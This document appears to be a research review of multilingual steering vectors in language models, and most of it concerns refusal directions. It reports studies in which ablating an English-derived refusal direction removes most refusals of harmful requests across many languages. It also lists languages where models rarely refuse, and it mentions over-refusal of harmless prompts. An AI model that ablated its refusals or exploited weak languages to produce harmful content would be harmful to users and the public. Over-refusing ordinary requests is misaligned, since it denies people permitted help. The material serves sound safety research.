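*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) computed vectors for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in nine models from the Llama 2, Qwen and BLOOMZ families. It covered 16 languages, using machine translations of English examples.

For six of the concepts, the researchers tested only whether the vectors could be used to recognise the concept, for example by picking out the fairer of two texts. Accuracy was at least 65% in every language known to be in a model's training data, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest result came from the smallest BLOOMZ model in Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of its training text. These results don't show that a truthfulness vector from English would make a model more truthful in Chichewa.

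Harmfulness was the only concept steered, so this part of the study is about refusal. An English vector made Llama 2 7B answer an average of 94% of harmful requests in eleven other languages, up from 6% without steering. The rate was highest in Japanese (99%) and lowest in Indonesian (88%). Steering each language with its own vector gave an average of 97%.

English worked well as a source language, even though the seven English vectors were, on average, rather different from those of other languages in this model. The harmfulness vector may have been an exception. If it wasn't, comparing the directions of two vectors is a poor way to predict whether one can replace the other.

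Xu and colleagues also tested whether languages with similar syntax have similar vectors. Across all language pairs, the correlation was close to zero, ranging from −0.12 to 0.21 in the nine models. Within groups of languages with similar amounts of training data, the average correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. Differences in training data can therefore hide a relationship with grammar as well as create a false one. However, vector similarity correlated about as strongly with family relationship, so it may come from shared vocabulary rather than shared syntax.

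### Certainty and source in Turkish

To make a model hedge more or overstate less, a researcher might build a vector from English sentences with and without "probably" or "reportedly". Turkish speakers can use similar words, but they also have to choose between the past endings *-DI* and *-mIş*, and *-mIş* suggests that they heard about the event or inferred it. The source of a claim is different from the speaker's certainty, since people can be sure of something they only heard about.

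An English hedging vector might make the model add *galiba* ("probably") and keep the ending *-DI*, which would express doubt without indicating where the information came from. If the vector made *-mIş* more common instead, "the water was probably cut off" could become "I hear the water was cut off". A vector meant to make a model sound more confident could replace *-mIş* with *-DI*, so that the model seems to vouch for second-hand news. An honesty test that checks only whether the water was cut off would miss this.

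Nobody appears to have published an experiment that steers or ablates the distinction between the Turkish endings. The best evidence on how models handle it comes from Karakaş and Şimşek, who compared ten unsteered models with people. They gave the models three tasks: filling a gap freely, filling it with a past-tense form, and choosing between two given forms. Like people, Gemma 3 27B used *-DI* more often for trustworthy sources, and it was the only model to do so clearly in all three tasks, by more than nine points each time. In the last task, no model's shift remained statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested.

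The task often affected the choice of ending more than the source did. For trustworthy sources, WiroAI's Turkish 8B model used *-DI* in 91.5% of its usable answers when it filled the gap freely, but in only 15.2% when it chose between two forms. A researcher who steered this model and tested it with only one task could easily conclude that it distinguished between sources when it just favored one ending overall.

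An experiment could separate the source of information from certainty by building two English vectors, one from sentences with "reportedly" and one from sentences with "probably". If English vectors can convey source, the "reportedly" vector should make *-mIş* more common than the "probably" vector does.

### Politeness and flattery in Japanese and Korean

Korean speakers, like Japanese speakers, have to choose a level of politeness even for a remark about the weather. *Bi-ga wa*, *bi-ga wayo* and *bi-ga omnida* all mean "it's raining", but the first suits a close friend, the second a casual acquaintance and the third a formal audience. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six of these speech styles, two of which are becoming less common. Korean also has separate honorific markers for the people a sentence mentions, so a speaker can show respect for a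 grandmother while talking casually to a sister.

A single English politeness vector can't contain all these distinctions. It might raise the level of every marker at once, which can cause errors. In Japanese, for example, speakers use respectful verbs for what a client does and humble verbs for what they do themselves. Steering towards respectful language in general could make a model wrongly use respectful verbs for its own actions.

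An English vector could still affect the parts of Japanese politeness that don't depend on verb forms. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) describes several, including a brief apology before a request and self-deprecating phrases such as "although I am still inexperienced". English speakers also apologise before asking a favour, so an English vector could plausibly make such apologies more common in Japanese. A judge might then rate the text as more polite even if the verb forms were wrong for the listener.

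Researchers who want to reduce flattery face the opposite problem. In English, they might build a steering vector by contrasting answers that praise a user's bad plan with answers that criticise it. In Japanese, respectful grammar isn't a sign of flattery, because an employee can use all the expected honorifics while telling a manager that a plan will fail. But if the flattering texts are more deferential, a vector that suppresses flattery might remove honorifics too and make honest criticism sound rude. To detect this, a test would have to score agreement with the user separately from correct verb forms.

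Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, looked for honorifics inside TinySwallow, a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts described a situation, such as a junior employee talking to a client's senior manager, and a probe predicted the appropriate level of politeness before the model chose a verb. The probe scored 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a random direction and 0.5 for guessing.

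However, there were only 56 items, and the probe may have detected the descriptions of people's status rather than the verb form the model was about to use. A similar probe for indirect refusals, such as declining an invitation with a hesitant *chotto...* ("it's a bit..."), scored 0.95, but Braun attributes that result to flaws in the test pairs. Braun describes a steering method for honorifics but does not test it, and no other experiment on steering them appears to have been published.

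### Removing gender bias

One way to measure gender bias in English is to check whether a word like "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man" along a gender direction. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) points out that this doesn't work directly in languages like Spanish, where a noun like *mesa* ("table") may lie on the feminine side for purely grammatical reasons. The paper therefore computes one direction for grammatical gender and another for gender in a word's meaning. Xiao and Li later found that the two are largely separable, which suggests that a researcher could remove stereotypes without damaging grammar, but only by using a direction that represents gender in meaning.

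Ablating an English gender direction might leave stereotypes in Spanish that depend on noun endings, or it might cause agreement errors such as *el mesa* instead of *la mesa*. Even a perfect ablation wouldn't make Czech output neutral. Without information about a nurse's gender, an English model can write "the nurse" and "they", but a Czech model has to use either the masculine or the feminine noun. It might always choose the masculine because that form is more common in its training text. Researchers would have to count both forms over many sentences to see whether the bias had shrunk or had just shifted to the other gender.

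Some experiments have tested removing gender across languages, unlike evidentials and honorifics. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) found signs that multilingual BERT represents gender partly with components that several languages share. Its method trains a probe to predict gender, ablates the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. This can remove a concept that occupies several directions, but only as far as linear probes can detect it.

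*Dual Debiasing* (2025) edits a model to remove stereotypes while keeping factual information about gender. It used prompts in one or more languages to make the edit and tested the result in another. German prompts reduced stereotyping the most in both German and Czech, even outperforming Czech prompts in Czech. Prompts in the language being tested worked better on a second measure, which the paper calls representational bias. Whether gender-bias removal transfers between languages therefore depends partly on the measure. German and Czech both have three grammatical genders, so the success of German prompts in Czech doesn't show that English prompts would work as well.

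Another measure uses biographies labelled with the person's gender and profession. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025), which removes gender and similar attributes from multilingual representations, trains a classifier to predict the profession and compares its accuracy for men and women. This is useful for detecting bias in tasks like screening job applicants. But the classifier doesn't generate text, so a method could do well on this measure and still cause agreement errors when a model writes Spanish.

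### Whether abstract behaviours transfer better

Liu and colleagues' experiment on figurative language and Rahbar's on subject-verb agreement can be compared directly, because both used each language's own direction as a baseline. Averaged over all the models and languages Liu and colleagues studied, a language's own directions raised the rate of figurative language by 8.9 points, and directions from other languages raised it by 8.2 points, or 92% as much. In Rahbar's experiment, directions from other languages had only 46% of the effect of a language's own.

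This fits the idea that abstract behaviours transfer better, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Rahbar took directions from probes and used a different model and measure of success. Brinkmann and colleagues could often change tense or number in several languages with a single shared sparse autoencoder feature, so grammatical concepts don't always transfer badly.

A fairer comparison would test both kinds of concept with the same method. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) does this for negation, conditionals and politeness in English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. Freenor and Alvarez used embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector but don't write text. They learned a shift from pairs of sentences in one language, such as a neutral sentence and a polite version, and used it to predict the vector of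 the changed sentence in another language. The average similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionals and 0.76 for politeness, where 1 is a perfect match. The politeness scores also varied the most between languages and models.

These differences are small, and a neutral sentence and its polite version are probably already similar, which would raise all the scores. Still, politeness transferred slightly less well than negation, the opposite of what one would expect if dependence on grammar were the problem. Politeness is more abstract than negation, which is part of the grammar of all seven languages but takes different forms, including separate words in English and verb endings in Japanese.

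A better explanation might be that transfer depends on whether two languages make the same distinction, however they express it. All seven languages distinguish "it is raining" from "it is not raining", and a valid argument in English is still valid in Telugu. But English doesn't have Korean's speech styles or the Turkish contrast between *-DI* and *-mIş*. If so, an English vector for negation should transfer well to Turkish, even though Turkish usually expresses negation with a suffix inside the verb. An English vector should be much less effective at steering the choice between the two past endings.

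## Whether one refusal direction serves every language

Speakers of every language can tell a harmful request, such as one for help with a burglary, from a harmless one. If transfer depends on whether two languages make the same distinction, a refusal direction computed from English should work in almost any language. Wang and colleagues found that it works in nearly all of the fourteen languages they tested and called it universal. Later studies mostly support this for directions computed from English, but directions computed from languages in which a model rarely refuses work much less well.

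### What "universal" could mean

The most modest claim is that the direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. A stronger claim is that a direction computed from any language works in all the others, so a researcher could compute one from Thai prompts and use it to steer the model in German. A separate claim, about geometry rather than behaviour, is that the directions computed from different languages are parallel.

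Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

Suppose the English refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the Thai one is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.96. If an activation lies 10 units along the Thai direction, ablating the English direction removes 9.6 units and leaves a remainder of length 2.8. With a similarity of 0.9, the remainder would be 4.4. Ablating one of two nearly parallel directions can therefore leave a good part of the other in place. Whether the model still refuses depends on what later layers do with the remainder.

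Directions also don't have to be parallel to have the same effect. Joad and colleagues showed this with eleven refusal directions, whose effects were hardest to tell apart at high steering strengths. At moderate strengths, the directions for unsafe requests raised refusals faster than those for incomplete requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. Strong steering could hide differences between languages in the same way.

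### Whether refusal tests the argument from grammar

The argument from grammar hardly applies to refusal, because no grammar requires speakers to mark whether a request is harmful. But the wording of refusals differs between languages. Wang and colleagues found that models usually begin refusals with "I" or its equivalent in English, German, Chinese and Russian. In Japanese and Korean, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B often begin with an apology.

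The direction that controls refusal seems to contain little information about this wording. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They computed one direction from harmful and harmless requests and another from activations during refusal and compliance. The two were almost perpendicular at every layer, with similarities between −0.10 and 0.10.

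Kompella and Mahajan then took harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered, and added the harm direction at each token the model generated. The model refused 65% of these requests, compared with about 13% when they added a random direction of equal size. It refused only 4% of harmless requests. Adding the direction computed from refusing and complying did not reliably cause refusals.

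Researchers can also change the style of a refusal separately. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), strengthening either of two sets of sparse autoencoder features made Gemma 2 9B refuse about 15% of harmless English questions. One set led the model to warn that learning Spanish could be dangerous, while the other led it to explain that a language model can't personally learn anything.

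Refusal is therefore a poor test of the argument from grammar. Even if an English refusal direction works in Korean, an English vector may not be able to make a model use the right Korean speech style or the Turkish ending *-mIş*. The refusal direction only has to trigger a refusal, which the model can then word as it normally would in Korean. Success does count against the broader claim that vectors from English can promote only English forms.

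### Directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai

Wang and colleagues translated the English prompts of Arditi and colleagues with Google Translate, which produced 572 harmful test requests in each language. They computed directions by the same procedure, using prompts in one language at a time and leaving out harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse. They measured the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The WildGuard classifier judged each reply after software translated it into English.

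Ablating the English refusal direction made models from four families comply with harmful requests far more often in every language where they normally refuse them, whatever its grammar or script. Yoruba, a West African language, was the only language in which the models already answered most of them. Ablation still raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%.

Wang and colleagues next took refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai in three models. Ablating any of these directions brought compliance close to or above 90% in all the "safety-aligned" languages, their term for languages in which the models normally refuse. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. Directions from Yoruba mostly did not, though they transferred somewhat better in Gemma than in the other two models.

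Adding a direction had the opposite effect. With the English, German or Thai direction added, Gemma answered no harmful requests in most languages. In Yoruba, the English direction only reduced compliance from 58% to 28%. The Korean and Japanese results are good evidence against the sweeping version of the argument from grammar, because the model had to turn a direction from English into a refusal in another language.

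These experiments support both claims about behaviour, at least for languages in which the model already refuses. But they have some gaps:

- Wang and colleagues added directions only to harmful requests, so the model might have started refusing harmless ones too.
- They had no random baseline outside English. For English, they ablated two other differences in means from Llama 3.1 8B, taken at different layers or positions. One had no effect on refusals, but the other reduced them from 99% to 55%, so ablating an unselected vector can also do a lot.
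- A reply can count as compliance without being harmful. In one Korean example, Gemma accepted the task after ablation but wrote something with the opposite message. Wang and colleagues describe such cases as a fairly small share.

Most of the rates are also too close to 100% to show whether one source is better than another. For example, a Thai direction might work slightly worse in German than in Chinese, and the difference wouldn't be visible.

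A milder intervention does reveal a difference. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ablated directions at a single layer instead of all layers. They compared the English direction with one computed from ten languages common on the web, including English. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the ten-language direction reduced refusals in those languages more than the English one did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two reduced refusals about equally. The English direction therefore seems to miss part of what controls refusal in other languages, or to include something specific to English.

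### Parallel directions and the separation of harmful requests

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by geometry. They compared each language's refusal direction with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in every other language. Similarity was high near the layer where they had extracted the direction, around layer 12 in Llama. Refusal directions in different languages therefore seem to be roughly parallel in these models.

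Kompella and Mahajan found the same in Sarvam-30B. In the middle of the model, the harm directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had similarities of about 0.95 with one another and about 0.90 with English. Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi are distant relatives of English, while Tamil and Malayalam belong to an unrelated family, so the similarity doesn't depend on the languages being related.

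Results differ for individual features. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the five features that best predicted harmful replies and the five that best predicted harmless ones, for each of eight languages in three models. In the late layers, English features were the least similar to those of other languages. Their similarity was at most about 0.10 in Llama and Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen. In Qwen, the similarity between Arabic and Russian harm features reached 0.68.

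This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of parallel directions. Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared harmful with harmless replies rather than requests, and five features are a small sample of the thousands that can contribute to a difference in means. Two directions can be parallel even if the features that contribute most to them differ. English was a good source in the intervention experiments despite having the least typical features, so similarity between individual features is a poor guide to whether a direction will transfer.

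If the directions are parallel, something else must explain why models refuse less often outside English. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is its average distance from the other prompts in its own group, and b is its average distance from the prompts in the other group:

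s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the two groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table shows the average scores.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 |

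English has the highest score in all three models, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba comes second in Llama and Qwen. By this measure, Llama separates harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to Yoruba's harmful prompts being tightly clustered but poorly separated from the harmless ones. The formula can give such prompts a higher score. If German prompts are on average 8 units from their own group and 10 from the other, their score is 0.2. If Yoruba prompts are 2 units from their own group and 3 from the other, their score is 0.33, even though the difference between the two distances is half as large. A model that barely understands Yoruba might well give all Yoruba prompts similar activations.

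This may mean that the explanation still holds, but it also means that the silhouette score is a bad test of it, because the score uses distance in all dimensions and position along the refusal direction is more relevant. Aziz and colleagues measured this position in 23 languages and found that harmful requests usually lay further along the direction than harmless ones, even in languages where the models seldom refused. Poor separation is therefore not the whole explanation.

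Wang and colleagues have better evidence that a request's position in activation space affects refusal. In six languages, they computed the difference vector between harmful requests that a model answered and those it refused. Adding this vector to refused requests made the models answer between 20% and 100% of them. Subtracting it from requests they had answered reduced compliance from 100% to 25% or less.

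### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in the original study for which models had seen very little text, so its results might have been specific to Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure in Qwen2.5-14B with three more such languages: Belarusian, a close relative of Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia; and Tajik, which is closely related to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet.

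The model already answered 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, so ablation had much less room to raise compliance in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova corrected for this by dividing the change by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A value of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, and 0 means that nothing changed. In Belarusian, ablating the English direction raised compliance from 0.24 to 0.99:

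Δ = (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.75 / 0.76 = 0.99

Ablating Bashkir's own direction changed compliance in Bashkir from 0.88 to 0.72:

Δ = (0.72 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) = −0.16 / 0.12 = −1.33

Ablating the direction lowered the model's compliance rate to 72%, the opposite of the intended effect. Without the rate before ablation for comparison, 72% might seem like a success.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered after each ablation, with the corrected value in brackets. The corrected values come from less rounded rates, so they differ slightly from those in the examples.

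| Source of the direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.25) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

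The correction changes the interpretation of the English direction most. The English direction raised compliance in Bashkir by only about 10 percentage points, but this was 81% of the possible increase. By the same calculation, the rise in Yoruba compliance from 57% to 87% in Gemma was 70% of the possible increase.

However, corrected values are unreliable when the starting compliance rate is high, because they depend on the few requests the model originally refused. It refused only about 69 of the 572 Bashkir requests and 46 of the Tajik ones. For the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.9% to 92.1% compliance. This includes the starting rate, so the corrected value of 0.13 could be due to chance.

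The scale is also lopsided. Its maximum is 1, but with Bashkir's starting rate its minimum is about −7, so a value of −1.30 represents a fall of only 16 percentage points. For a decrease, it makes more sense to divide by the starting rate. By that measure, the model stopped answering about 18% of the requests it had answered before.

It is unclear why ablating Bashkir's own direction would make the model refuse more. The direction may be mostly noise, and removing it could have damaged some replies so much that the classifier counted them as refusals.

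The Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% and in English from 4.9% to 33.2%. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. Ivanova had no random baseline, but Korznikov and colleagues reached at most 13% by adding random directions, and both increases are larger than that. The Tajik direction probably contains part of the shared refusal direction along with a lot of noise.

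In this model, therefore, a direction found in one language doesn't always work in the others. The method of finding the direction may be the reason. Ablating the English direction removed most of the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model seems to use much the same direction in those languages. But that direction is hard to find from Bashkir prompts, because the method relies on the difference that accompanies refusal, and the model refuses only about one in eight harmful Bashkir requests.

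Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova describes the effects in Bashkir and Tajik as partial, which is true relative to the starting rates: the model stopped answering 96% of the requests it had answered in Belarusian, but only 53% in each of the other two languages. In percentage points, however, the falls in Bashkir and Tajik were about twice as large as in Belarusian. The English direction clearly has a strong effect in Bashkir and Tajik, though not enough to make the model refuse reliably.

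The refusal directions are less consistently parallel across languages than in the original study. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to it. The Bashkir direction was perpendicular to it, with a similarity of −0.01. The directions were closer at other layers, with Bashkir most similar to English around layers 35 to 40 and Tajik around layers 20 to 25. Directions that look unrelated at one layer may therefore be similar at another.

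Separation between harmful and harmless prompts was clearest in English (0.356), followed by Belarusian (0.169), Yoruba (0.085), Tajik (0.065) and Bashkir (0.046). Yoruba's odd position in the smaller Qwen model does not recur here.

Grammar explains these results poorly. The Japanese and Korean directions transferred well, even though both languages put the verb last, as Bashkir and Tajik do and English and Belarusian do not. Tajik and Persian have very similar grammar, and speakers of one can largely understand the other. Yet Ivanova's model refused only 8% of harmful requests in Tajik, while Aziz and colleagues found that a smaller version of the same model refused 67% in Persian. The two languages differ much more in script and in the amount of training text available.

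Aziz and colleagues also used examples from one language to adjust a classifier for another, and looked for patterns in the results by language family and script. They found none that held across their three models, but they consider six low-resource languages too few to draw conclusions about typology.

### The other directions in English refusals

English refusals may depend on more than one direction, since earlier research found families of directions that can each control refusal. *Minionese* tests whether such directions carry over to other languages. For each of three models, it takes the difference between English requests the model refused and those it answered as the first direction, then finds four more, each perpendicular to all the others. It measures each direction by its margin, which is how much further harmful requests lie along that direction than harmless ones do.

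Only the first direction has a substantial margin outside English. The table shows its average margin. The units differ between models, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

The other four directions have margins near or below zero in other languages. The second direction's margin averages −0.9 in Qwen and −0.4 in Aya, where it is negative for Japanese and Korean. A negative margin means harmless requests lie further along the direction than harmful ones, so adding the direction could blur the distinction it is supposed to strengthen.

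The training procedure rewarded all five directions for separating requests in other languages as well as in English. The last four still failed to do so, which makes the result more convincing. But the procedure also penalised later directions for having larger English margins than earlier ones, and required them to be perpendicular to the first. If languages share one main direction, the first will capture most of it and leave little for the rest. The result is therefore good evidence that languages share mainly one direction for refusal, but it doesn't show that the other four are specific to English, because they may just be weak.

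These results also measure margins rather than the effects of interventions, and a direction with a small margin may still steer well. In Llama, the first direction's margin in other languages is only about a quarter of its English margin, yet Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals in most languages by ablating an English direction from the same model. In the languages with the least training text, such as Zulu and Guaraní, even the first direction has a margin close to zero. Adding the English direction could still affect refusal there, as in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model hardly uses it on its own.

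*Minionese* also reports that the directions used to detect harm differ between languages. Even for high-resource languages such as Spanish and Chinese, they are 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones (cosine similarities of about 0.77 to 0.42). For the languages with the least text, the angles are close to 90 degrees.

*Minionese* probably differs from Wang and colleagues' findings because of its method. It computes these angles from probes, and the probes for two languages can point in rather different directions even when the difference between the average harmful request and the average harmless one is much the same in both. The difference in means is more relevant for predicting whether an intervention transfers, because researchers steer with it.

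### The effect of translated prompts

All these researchers built their non-English directions from translations of English prompts, in most cases made with Google Translate. An advantage is that the requests have the same content in every language, so differences between the directions can't come from differences in topic.

But translation could also make the directions look more alike than they are. A translated request often keeps the English sentence structure, and it asks for something an English-speaking researcher considered harmful. People writing in Thai or Korean would phrase requests differently and might ask for other things. If a model's activations reflect that a Thai sentence was translated from English, they may be closer to the English ones than they would be for ordinary Thai.

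The opposite problem is more likely in languages that translation software handles badly. A bad translation can lose the harmful part of a request, leaving the model nothing to refuse. Averaging over such prompts gives a weak and noisy direction. Wang and colleagues checked their prompts by translating them back into English and comparing the meaning with the original. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. Ivanova reviewed the new translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native knowledge of the three target languages. Ivanova was least confident about Bashkir, whose refusal direction worked worst.

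Refusal is also hard to measure in these languages. Wang and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B's replies to harmful Yoruba requests translated before judging them, and found that the model refused about 43% of the requests. Aziz and colleagues tested the same model on the same collection of prompts with a different judge and measured 67%, but they found that their judge tends to overcount refusals. For English, the two studies differ by less than two points.

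Some refusals in Yoruba may occur because the model didn't understand the request, rather than because the request was harmful. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests and 43.5% of harmful ones. A direction computed from such refusals could represent confusion as much as harm, which would help explain why Yoruba directions transfer badly.

The best evidence on prompts that aren't plain machine translations comes from Aziz and colleagues, who used harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote some of the requests, including ones about local religious and political tensions, and corrected translations of the others. Aziz and colleagues then added the refusal direction they had computed from ten widely used languages, none of which is spoken mainly in Indonesia. The share of harmful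 requests refused rose from 6.0% to 71.5% in Qwen2.5 7B, from 14.9% to 92.7% in Gemma 2 9B and from 16.2% to 62.4% in Llama 3.1 8B.

The shared direction is therefore not just a product of translated test prompts. But these rates come only from harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless requests the models would also have refused. The direction also still came from translated prompts. In a direct test, native speakers of Thai or Korean would write their own harmful and harmless requests, and researchers would compare the direction computed from these with the one computed from translated English. If both were equally close to the English direction and steered equally well, translation would be unlikely to explain why the direction appears universal.

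## Why models refuse less often in some languages

Qwen2.5-14B answers nearly all harmful requests in Tajik but few in English, even though the English refusal direction also affects refusal in Tajik. Possible reasons include grammar, a shortage of Tajik text, the Cyrillic script, limited safety training and poor translations. Refusal could fail because the model doesn't represent the request's meaning, because it represents the meaning but not the harm, or because it represents both and still answers.

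### Compliance rates by language

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three models answered without any intervention, in tests by Wang and colleagues.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
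| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The models had different safety training, so only comparisons within a column show an effect of language. In all three columns, Yoruba has the highest rate of the fourteen languages tested, followed by Korean and Japanese.

A model can fail to refuse a request and still give a harmless reply. In Belarusian, Ivanova measured a compliance rate of 24% but an attack success rate of 16%. Small models may not understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) sorted the replies that models gave when they didn't use an external tool. For Qwen2.5-3B, 22.2% of these replies in Lao and 20.0% in Haitian Creole were refusals. In most of the others, the model misunderstood the request or avoided answering in that language.

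### Newer models and official tests

Newer models still have gaps between languages, though English isn't always the safest. According to *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. With only 14 requests per language, the exact rates are uncertain, but the 55-point gap between English and Igala is unlikely to be chance. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested Gemma 4 31B, a more recent open model, in seven languages. The model directly answered between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo.

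The gap is smaller or reversed in Spanish. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, had native speakers rate replies to adversarial requests in English and Mexican Spanish. With text-only requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of harmful replies was 11.6% in English and 12.3% in Spanish, while GPT-5's was 17.7% in English and 10.5% in Spanish. Different people rated each language, so differences between the raters may explain part of GPT-5's lower rate in Spanish.

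One model can also refuse more often in a language than in English while another refuses less often. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma 3 27B refused 71.9% of harmful requests in English and 91.5% in Telugu, while Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% in English and 66.8% in Telugu. Gemma may refuse more requests of every kind in Telugu, so its higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it recognises harm better there. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

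*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by government institutes from several countries, in which people rated replies from Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. In every language, the share of acceptable replies was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English share. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The gaps are probably smaller partly because none of the ten languages is as poorly resourced as Tajik or Igala.

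AI developers also acknowledge the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that the model's output quality varies by language.

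### Grammar and the amount of text

The next table compares five languages in Qwen2.5-14B. The resource class rates how much data and software exist for a language, from 0 (least) to 5 (most).

| Language | Resource class | Native speakers (millions) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 | 4.9 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 | 24.7 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 | 61.5 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 | 87.9 |
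| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 | 92.0 |

Models refuse less often in languages with fewer resources, and the number of speakers matters much less. Yoruba has about nine times as many speakers as Belarusian, but the model refuses far less often in Yoruba.

Tajik is an Indo-European language, like English, and Yoruba isn't, yet the model does worse in Tajik. This counts against grammar as the only explanation, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Related languages don't always have similar grammar, and Yoruba's word order is closer to English, with the verb before the object, while Tajik puts the verb last. Confusion may also account for some of the Yoruba refusals, as it may in the smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

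Hindi and Sinhala make a better comparison because they belong to the same branch of Indo-European and both put the verb last and use postpositions, but much more Hindi text exists on the web. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B refused 66.3% of harmful requests in Hindi and 41.4% in Sinhala. The gap was also about 25 points in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two languages also differ in other ways, including script.

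Differences between models are even stronger evidence against grammar as the cause. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen refused only 22.9%. In Amharic, the rates were 72.7% and 4.4%. Grammar could still make a language harder for some models than for others, but grammar alone can't explain why one model answers harmful requests when another of similar size refuses most of them in the same language.

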